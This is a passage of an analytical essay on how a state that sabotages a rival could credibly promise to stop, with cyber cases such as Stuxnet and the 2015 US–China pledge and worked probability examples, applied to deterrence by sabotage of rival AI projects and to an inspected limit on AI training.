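Algeria helped to arrange the settlements of both 1975 and 1981. The American pledge to Iran was part of a declaration by the Algerian government, which the United States and Iran each accepted separately, so the two enemies never had to sign the same document. A go-between can similarly convey a promise to stop sabotage as a conditional message, for example that a country's accidents are likely to end if it closes a certain facility.

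A go-between can deliver the promise without saying who sent it, which helps if either side wants to deny having bargained. But if the target does not know who is behind the damage, an anonymous promise is of little value, because the target cannot tell whether the sender has any control over the saboteurs. If the target already knows, the go-between hides the coercer's role only from everyone else. This may be enough, since the coercer mainly wants to avoid a public admission.

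A go-between adds most when it is willing to refuse. Suppose the target sees a 40 per cent chance that the coercer's promise is sincere, and that the go-between always passes on sincere promises but detects and rejects half of the false ones. By Bayes's rule, the arrival of the message raises the chance of sincerity to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57.

If the go-between passes on everything, the chance stays at 40 per cent. But a go-between can detect false promises only if it knows a good deal about the coercer's plans, which the coercer may not want to share with a country that also talks to its enemy. Oman gave the United States and Iran a useful place to meet, but there is no sign that it could have told Iran what Israel's saboteurs intended.

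Yarhi-Milo's argument about secret assurances is also somewhat weaker here, because it relies on the target's power to publish them. When a third government passes on an offer by word of mouth, the coercer can say that the go-between misunderstood. The coercer therefore risks less by making the offer, which makes the offer weaker evidence that it will stop.

### Pauses timed to talks

A coercer can also show goodwill by stopping for a while when negotiations begin. FireEye noticed a further fall in Chinese hacking just before Xi's visit in 2015 and thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. If so, China paused without announcing or admitting anything. But the pause was hard to distinguish from the decline already under way, and a government that only wanted a quiet summit would have behaved the same way as one preparing to stop for good.

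The evidence would be much stronger if the coercer privately named the dates in advance. Suppose a serious failure occurs in 60 per cent of weeks with sabotage and 5 per cent of weeks without it, and the coercer says there will be no sabotage in four particular weeks. If it controls the saboteurs and means what it says, the probability that all four weeks pass without a serious failure is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. If the sabotage continues, the probability is only 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent. Four quiet weeks are about 32 times as likely if the coercer keeps its word as they are if the sabotage continues.

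A quiet period is much weaker evidence of a pause when sabotage is rare. At the rates used earlier, the chance of an incident in a given month is 20 per cent with sabotage and 2 per cent without, so four quiet months are only 2.25 times as likely if the coercer has paused as if it hasn't. The quiet would have to last more than a year to be as strong evidence as the four weeks in the first example, and the talks might be over by then.

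If a coercer privately tells the target when the sabotage will pause, and it then pauses on those dates, the target has good evidence of who is behind it, because few people could predict the pause without controlling or knowing the saboteurs. The target could not easily prove this to anyone else, particularly if the coercer gave the dates by word of mouth. So the coercer can identify itself to the target while still denying everything in public. The target also learns whether the government making the offer can speak for the saboteurs, which Iran could not tell in 2021, when the machines at Natanz failed days after talks began.

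But a coercer that can pause the failures on a chosen date has also shown that it can restart them, so the pause makes its threat more believable as well as its promise. A coercer may also do the opposite and step up its attacks just before stopping. According to The Week, Chauhan said that India's strategy in 2025 was to deliver the last strike, and that its forces had clearance to attack Sargodha again even after Pakistan had made contact for talks. A saboteur that wanted the last strike would cause a burst of failures just when the target was looking for a reason to trust it.

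### Giving up access

The coercer could go further by giving up its access to the target's systems, which would address the fear that remains after a pause. The 2015 pledge did not require this, and FireEye's report describes the result. In the months around and after the summit, suspected Chinese groups were still planting backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a network, at American companies, including a healthcare organization and an aerospace firm. One group had broken into a software company in 2012 and packed up data on navigation projects in 2014. It returned early in 2016 and looked at files on the same project, but took nothing.

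FireEye's list of cases from this period includes stolen passwords and files prepared for removal, but no confirmed theft of a company's business data. A generous interpretation is that the hackers had orders to look without stealing, but they might have been keeping the option to steal later, or FireEye might have missed the theft. Ending the intrusions would have been more reassuring than ending only the thefts.

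A coercer that shows the target how it got in gives up something valuable. Flemming and Rowe (2015) explain in *Cyber Coercion* that most attack methods are much less effective after their first use, because specialists analyse them and develop defences. They note that planners considered a cyberattack before the NATO air strikes on Libya but decided against it, partly because they might lose the capability for later use. If a government hesitates to lose such a tool even in war, revealing one to an enemy shows some seriousness about its promise to stop.

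The gesture's weakness is that the target cannot know whether the coercer has another way in. If the target thinks the coercer was equally likely to have had one, two or three ways in, then after the coercer gives one up, there is still a two-in-three chance that at least one remains. The target may even become more worried, because it now knows how far the coercer had got. A disclosure is most useful when it helps the target search for other intrusions, but that kind of disclosure also damages the coercer's operations elsewhere.

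This method reveals authorship more clearly than a pause does. The coercer could hide its role by quietly reporting the weakness to the company that made the software, which would then send a fix to all its customers. Security researchers routinely report weaknesses this way, so the fix would not implicate any government. But the target would not know that it had received a concession. The coercer could privately tell the target which fix to look for and when, which would again limit the admission to the target.

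Some threat may remain even after the coercer removes its access, because others can copy its tools and it cannot promise that they won't use them. Stuxnet spread to many civilian machines that its makers presumably had no interest in, and according to Flemming and Rowe, its code eventually appeared in criminal attacks. A target that had made a deal and then found familiar code in its network would naturally blame the coercer.

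### Sabotage that can be undone

Most sabotage does damage that the attacker cannot undo, so the attacker cannot offer repair in return for compliance. Flemming and Rowe propose attacks that the attacker can reverse, such as encrypting data with a key that only the attacker holds. They argue that a target may give in sooner if it knows that compliance will bring repair. They give no example of a state that has tried this, so the proposal rests on reasoning and on what criminals do when they hold files to ransom.

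Reversibility changes the target's choice in a way that is easy to add to the earlier condition. Let R be the value of what the coercer could restore, and s the chance that it does so if the target complies. If the target gets nothing back by defying, complying is better when

(p − q)C + sR > B.

Suppose as before that B is 10, C is 30 and p is 0.8, but that the target distrusts the coercer enough to put q at 0.6. The pressure on the target is then only 6, which is less than B, so it refuses. If the coercer has also locked up data worth 8 and has a 75 per cent chance of restoring it, that adds 6. The total of 12 exceeds B, so the target complies. It now has something else to gain from complying, though the coercer's promise to stop is no more believable than before.

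Restoring the data also gives the target immediate evidence that somebody has kept part of a bargain. The coercer could release the data in stages as the target dismantles its project, so that neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. But the coercer could still attack again later, and after releasing the last of the data it would have less to offer in return for the target's good behaviour.

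Flemming and Rowe concede that repairs may take time and that nobody can restore lost opportunities. A research team that gets its data back after six months has still lost six months, which may have been the main harm if it is racing a rival. The target may also refuse to let an enemy repair its systems, since the enemy could use the repair to install a new way in. Flemming and Rowe suggest that a third party the target trusts might have to do the work.

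Whoever can undo the damage almost certainly caused it or is in touch with whoever did. Flemming and Rowe don't see this as a problem, because they think a coercer should normally acknowledge its attacks to make its demands clear. They recommend digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key, and note that the signature could be in a concealed message. They also report that many of Stuxnet's creators thought the virus would have been more valuable if Iran had known who sent it.

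A state could sign a promise to stop without giving its name. It could leave a digitally signed mark in the target's systems and later sign the promise with the same key. The target would then know that the promise came from whoever had left the mark, even if nothing public linked the key to a government. This would help most where several states are under suspicion, because it would stop an impostor from bargaining over somebody else's sabotage. It would not show that the signer meant to keep the promise or controlled every other saboteur.

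### The law of countermeasures

International law already provides for a form of pressure that ends when the target complies. This is the countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may take in response to another state's illegal act. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Governments and courts widely treat much of their content as existing law, although the articles are not a treaty.

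Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to induce another state to meet its legal obligations, not to punish it. The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow the acting state to resume its own obligations afterwards. Article 52 generally requires the acting state first to call on the other to comply, give notice of its decision to act and offer to negotiate. Article 53 requires the acting state to end the measures as soon as the other has complied. These rules contain the demand, the threat and the assurance that Pauly finds in every case of coercion. Their preference for reversible measures resembles Flemming and Rowe's proposal.

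Secret sabotage fits the rules on countermeasures badly. A target that believes its machines are failing by accident has received neither a demand nor an offer to talk. Much sabotage would fall outside the rules even if it were done openly. The target must have broken the law first, and not every rival that builds something alarming has done so. Countermeasures must also be proportionate and may not involve the use of force, which may rule out sabotage that does serious physical damage. A state that takes them against the wrong culprit is itself responsible for an illegal act.

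Governments disagree about how strict the duty to give notice is when the response is a covert cyber operation. Article 52 allows urgent measures without notice when a state needs them to preserve its rights. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, went further in a 2018 speech. He said a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion was not always legally required to give notice first, because it should not have to expose highly sensitive capabilities. Supporters of this view can also argue that a warned opponent may fix the weakness the response depends on.

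Critics can reply that a response nobody recognizes cannot induce anyone to comply, which is the only lawful reason for it. The target might also take it for an unprovoked attack and retaliate. The British argument is strongest before an operation begins, when a warning could ruin it. It is much weaker once the damage is done, because the coercer can then say what it wants and when it will stop without explaining how it got in.

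Article 52 also does not require the notice to be public. It refers to notifying the responsible state, here the target, so a coercer could in principle comply by sending a private message while still refusing to comment publicly. The target would learn who was behind the pressure, what it had to do, and that the law required the pressure to end once it complied. But the target could publish the message, and a coercer that could not accept that risk would have to forgo the reassurance the notice might have provided.

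## Can a state promise to stop sabotaging an AI project?

Writers on AI deterrence have said much more about how a state could make a threat of sabotage believable than about how it could promise to leave a rival alone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists seven conditions that a threat must meet to deter a dangerous AI project. The rival must be unable to build the AI without crossing a red line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterrer needs both the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must base its decision on weighing the two.

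None of the seven conditions requires the deterrer to spare a state that stays behind the line. Abecassis doesn't read this requirement into the condition about harm, though one could, since harm that the rival expects to suffer anyway gives it no reason to hold back. He ends by calling for research on "credible assurances for benefits sharing". In Pauly's terms, a share of the benefits is a carrot, and offering it doesn't remove the stick, so a state could receive its share and still have its machines sabotaged.

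Other writers on reassurance mostly discuss how the state building the AI could reassure a state that might attack it. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, considers how to avert such attacks in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). One option he gives is to "reassure and reward" the potential attacker, for example by sharing technology or deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable. He cites Pauly to show that such offers can also lack credibility, and thinks they work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that preventive war is more plausible if a state cannot credibly commit not to use AI to dominate others. Barnett and Scher (2025) come closer to discussing the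 saboteur's promise in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a list of research questions also from MIRI. They ask what could make non-aggression credible and what de-escalation would look like, but leave both questions open.

A bargain would need promises from both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The United States would have equally little reason to trust a Russian promise to leave its remaining AI projects alone.

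### Does it matter who did it?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulty of attribution among the reasons MAIM would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can trace the saboteur.

If the saboteur only wants delay, Hendrycks and Khoja are right. Anonymity even helps the saboteur in that case, because a victim that does not know whom to blame cannot easily retaliate.

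They are partly right about deterrence. A government may hold back from starting a project because it expects somebody to sabotage it. But it must also expect that nobody will sabotage the smaller project it would run instead, and its rivals may object to different things. One might fear only AI that does AI research by itself, while another might resent any model better than its own. If an unclaimed attack hits the smaller project, the government cannot tell which rival it has provoked or how much more it would have to give up.

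Compellence depends much more on attribution, since the target has to know whose terms it would be accepting. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line if other communication has failed, but an anonymous breakdown would be a poor signal.

They also defend vague red lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive the attack would have to be. But a state gives up very little in peacetime by staying well away from that line, whereas staying equally far from a vague limit on AI means giving up models it could have built and sold. If it goes closer, it cannot be confident that its rivals will regard it as compliant. A vague limit therefore extends the threat to more activities but weakens the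 promise to leave the permitted ones alone.

### What a state keeps by complying

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, object that halting AI development would be about as bad for a state as suffering a MAIM attack, since it would lose its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because it could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and make it divert money from research to protection. If the state kept strengthening its defences and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would learn how hostile its intentions were. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it foresaw this response.

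The objection is much stronger once a project is under way. Take the earlier example of a project that costs 20 and would yield 30. A state that has spent nothing and thinks sabotage will ruin the finished project with probability p expects to gain 10 − 30p, so it should stay out if p is above 1/3. Once it has spent the 20, it cannot get the money back by stopping, so it should continue unless sabotage is certain. If it still has 5 of the 20 left to spend, it should stop only if p is above 5/6.

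To stop a nearly finished project, the coercer therefore usually has to threaten something the target would keep if it complied. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the stakes. Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a project, and delay would not deter a state hoping for world dominance, so the threat would probably have to extend to targets beyond the project.

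Suppose the state would gain 30 from finishing its project and has nothing left to spend on it. If it continues, there is an 80 per cent chance of sabotage that would ruin the project and do 20 of damage to the state's ordinary AI industry. Continuing is therefore worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10. Stopping prevents further loss on the project, but the coercer might still attack the industry. If the chance of that attack is q, stopping is worth −20q, so the state should stop only if q is below one half. Without the threat to the industry, the coercer would have almost nothing to promise, but the state would continue the project.

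A proposed treaty gives some idea of what such a state might keep. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training with less would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. But states could keep using existing AI and training smaller models.

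The treaty would make this permitted industry easier for both inspectors and saboteurs to find. It would ban concentrations of computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a fairly modest business could need a monitored site.

Rivals might well stay interested in the permitted industry. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI development, and that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. They offer this as a reason to believe threats of sabotage, but it also makes promises to stop harder to believe.

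### A promise without a demand

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He would combine this restraint with good intelligence about rival programmes, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, meaning protection against attacks and the ability to recover from them. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single breakthrough gives one country complete dominance. If he is right, neither country has much reason to attack the other's laboratories.

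Mazarr's commitment does not depend on the other state giving anything up, so it is not a coercive assurance. A state can therefore offer it more easily without admitting past sabotage, but cannot use it to persuade a rival to stop a project. The commitment would also be most likely to fail if AI advanced suddenly, because a government that thought its rival was weeks from permanent dominance would hardly feel bound by an old promise of restraint. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and that leaders might act on a mistaken belief in a sudden breakthrough.

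Resilience, like the training offered to Iran, would reduce a target's need for any promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. But resilience also weakens coercion. In the example, if better protection cut the possible damage to the ordinary industry from 20 to 5, continuing the forbidden project would be worth 6 − 4, or 2. The state would then continue even if it completely trusted the coercer's promise.

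Mazarr's proposals could also undermine one another. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them, which would make it harder for a rival to confirm that a state was keeping to a limit. He also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes. If the United States got that knowledge by breaking into laboratories, China would have good reason to doubt the US commitment to restraint.

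### A rival that could restart

In 1963 the Soviet Union could see that American missiles had left Turkey. A state that gives up a forbidden AI project leaves much less evidence, because it can keep the same chips and researchers for permitted work. It can also restart the project at any time. MIRI's essay adds that developers can considerably improve a model after training it, so a model that was within the limit when inspectors saw it might later exceed it. If AIs that could automate AI research already existed, states might have to delete them, and Barnett and Scher think the deletion would be difficult to verify.

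Observers outside the project would struggle to check any of this. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proposers acknowledge. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart, and that inspections intrusive enough to distinguish them could expose military and commercial secrets.

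A coercer therefore has a strong reason to keep its secret access after a deal. Barnett and Scher suggest that stability may depend on such access. They write that for threats of sabotage to restrain AI development, security would have to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups but be weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another's projects. One of their research questions is how AI development could be "exposed to sabotage by the right actors". If so, a coercer that gave up its access would reduce stability. It could promise at most not to use the access for sabotage, and the target would remain vulnerable permanently.

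Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the United States develop AI first and then copy it, rather than sabotage its development. In that case, China would concentrate on espionage, which the United States could not easily distinguish from preparation for sabotage.

### A limit that keeps moving

The forbidden level of AI might also change. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its limits after it took effect. This makes technical sense because better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

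Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After five years, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. To keep the permitted level of ability the same, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 3 × 10²², close to the 10²² threshold below which the treaty would not require approval. The restrictions on AI research that Scher and colleagues also propose could slow these efficiency gains but would probably not stop them.

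A coercer could therefore ask for a lower limit simply to preserve the original bargain. The target would see that it had given up one part of its industry and its rival now wanted another, which is the second mile that worried Schelling. If sabotage resumed while the two argued about the new limit, each could plausibly accuse the other of breaking the deal. Critics of MAIM often warn that a developer could approach a red line in steps too small to justify an attack, but a coercer could also move the line towards the developer in small steps.

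### Other saboteurs

The target may have several rivals, and a promise from one does not bind the others. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They add that even allies would have reason to worry about a project that might escape human control. Mueller mentions that AI companies might attack their commercial competitors.

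Adding possible saboteurs weakens the promise to spare permitted projects more than it strengthens the threat against forbidden ones. Suppose each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging a forbidden project and a 20 per cent chance of sabotaging a permitted one. With one rival, compliance lowers the target's risk of sabotage by 60 percentage points. With three, the chance that at least one sabotages the project is 99 per cent if it is forbidden and 49 per cent if it is permitted, so compliance lowers the risk by only 50 points. With five, sabotage of a forbidden project is almost certain, but the risk to a permitted one has risen to 67 per cent, so the reduction is only 33 points.

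If one of the three rivals made a fully reliable promise, the risk to a permitted project would fall only from 49 to 36 per cent. The rivals' decisions would not really be independent, since some might coordinate and others might wait for another to act. Still, a target with several enemies would be unwise to give up much for a promise from one of them.

### What could make the promise easier

Large AI projects do make it easier in one way for a coercer to stop, because developing the most advanced models still takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. If a state dismantled its largest clusters, the coercer might see it rebuilding them long before it could finish a forbidden model. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" for the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If that is long enough for the coercer to notice and respond, the coercer might need only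 one successful campaign, rather than continued sabotage, to prevent a restart.

This advantage could disappear if developers learned to build dangerous AI with fewer chips. It is also much smaller if the target keeps its clusters for permitted work. MIRI points out in its essay that developers can go back to an earlier version if a training run is corrupted, so a single act of sabotage might set them back only briefly.

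Methods of sabotage also become less effective as defenders discover them. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could keep sabotaging one another, since each might eventually close all the other's ways in. They regard this as a possible source of instability, because sabotage would no longer hold back dangerous projects. However, it would reassure a state that had complied, because the coercer's promise would become easier to believe as its ability to break it declined. But a coercer that expected to lose its methods might use the remaining ones early, or save the best ones for a crisis.

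Inspections could give both sides better evidence. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how the chips were being used. A coercer that could rely on inspectors would have less need for hidden access, and the target could treat any it found as a sign of bad faith. The inspectors could also keep records of breakdowns for both governments to consult later.

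The treaty would only partly separate inspection from spying, because it would also support independent verification by the United States and China and use intelligence agencies to help find chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. An inspector who learned how a data centre worked would also know a good deal about how to damage it.

Their overview of the treaty's enforcement measures includes "Disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed". Any promise not to sabotage a party's AI would therefore have to depend on that party's compliance, which somebody would have to judge. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, so if one accused the other of cheating, both would have seats on it.

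### Sabotage as a way of life

Governments might get used to sabotage. Abecassis reports in MIRI's essay that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Development slowed on both sides but continued. He had not yet seen it stop, even when players used unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or air strikes.

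He calls this a limited sample, and players in a game do not face the consequences a government would face if it lost such a race. The exercises also do not show why nobody gave way. The players may have thought the sabotage too weak to matter much, thought the prize too valuable to give up, or expected the sabotage to continue whatever they did. Someone running a future exercise could distinguish between these explanations by asking the players, before each move, how much sabotage they expect if they stop and how much if they carry on.

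When both sides are using sabotage, each can offer to stop if the other does. To see how long such a truce could survive cheating, suppose that each month a state gains 4 by slowing its rival down and loses 6 when its rival does the same to it. Mutual sabotage then leaves each side with a net loss of 2 a month, while a truce leaves both at zero. A state that cheats gains 4 a month until its rival finds out, after which both return to sabotage permanently.

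Let δ be the value a government places on a gain next month compared with the same gain now, and n the number of months before its rival detects the cheating. Adding up the future gains and losses, cheating pays only if

δⁿ < 2/3.

At δ = 0.98, a truce can hold as long as each side would detect cheating within 20 months. Governments that expect the race to end soon care less about the distant future, which lowers δ. At δ = 0.95 they would have to detect cheating within seven months, and at δ = 0.9 within three. A target relying on quiet months alone needed about eleven of them to become 90 per cent sure that sabotage had stopped, so a truce in a fast race would need much better evidence.

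The example assumes that each side eventually detects cheating with certainty and never mistakes an accident for sabotage. With thousands of chips and several faults a day, a truce that ended after the first suspicious breakdown would not last long. The governments would need some way to investigate a fault before retaliating.

### An inspected limit and a joint investigation

Two states could agree to an inspected limit on AI training and pledge not to sabotage each other's projects that comply with it. Each state would register the sites where it kept large numbers of chips and let inspectors check that training there stayed within the limit. The limit would stay fixed for, say, three years, and the pledge would remain in force while the two sides negotiated any change. This would give the target some assurance that sabotage would not resume as soon as the two sides disagreed about the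 next limit.

The pledge could copy the ban on direct and indirect attacks in the agreement between India and Pakistan, which required no admission of past acts. The pledge would cover suppliers and staff as well as registered buildings. Each government would also promise to remove any hidden access once inspections were working, although neither could be sure that the other had done so.

If a registered site suffered a serious and unusual failure, its government could ask for a joint investigation. Engineers from both countries, and perhaps from a neutral one, would examine the failed equipment and say whether the failure looked like an accident, but they would not have to name a culprit. The government could also report the failure through an emergency channel, a measure Barnett and Scher suggest studying, before its military or intelligence services responded.

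Even a fallible investigation could protect an honest coercer from bad luck. In the earlier example, with a monthly failure rate of 2 per cent without sabotage and 20 per cent with it, one failure cut the target's confidence that sabotage had stopped from 50 to 9 per cent. Now suppose that the investigators correctly identify 80 per cent of accidents but mistake 10 per cent of sabotage for accidents. If they judge the failure accidental, the target's confidence becomes

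(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1) = 0.44.

The failure then does little harm to the agreement. If the investigators decide it was not an accident, the target's confidence falls to 2 per cent. For simplicity, the example assumes that any failure in a month when sabotage continues is sabotage.

The target might refuse to let a rival examine its broken machines, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give about inspections in general. Neutral engineers would be easier to accept, but few countries have both the necessary experts and the trust of Washington and Beijing. A coercer that took part in the examination could also learn which sabotage methods the investigators can recognize, then use others next time.

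Investigators might find evidence of sabotage but be unable to say who was responsible. The target might then still suspect its partner in the agreement, and the partner might suspect that the target had staged the failure to justify leaving. The two governments could agree in advance to investigate again, or to share intelligence about other suspects, before either withdrew. That would protect the agreement from a third state that wanted to destroy it, but would also give a cheating partner more time.

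The governments might not control everyone whose cooperation they need. Mueller notes that the American government has only limited influence over the private companies that do most of the country's AI work. Those companies might resist inspections or training limits, and a Chinese government that doubted their compliance would want to keep its own ways of watching them. Secret projects would also remain outside the pledge, because a state could hardly register one without revealing it, yet a rival would probably fear them more than any registered project.

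A sudden advance in AI would be the hardest test of the pledge. Hendrycks and Khoja write that under MAIM, states would disrupt rival superintelligence projects they saw as "imminent threats". A government that believed it had only days to prevent a catastrophe would not wait for a joint investigation, and it might attack a project that was within the limit. The pledge would protect a state only while its rival remained convinced that a permitted project was not about to become much more dangerous.
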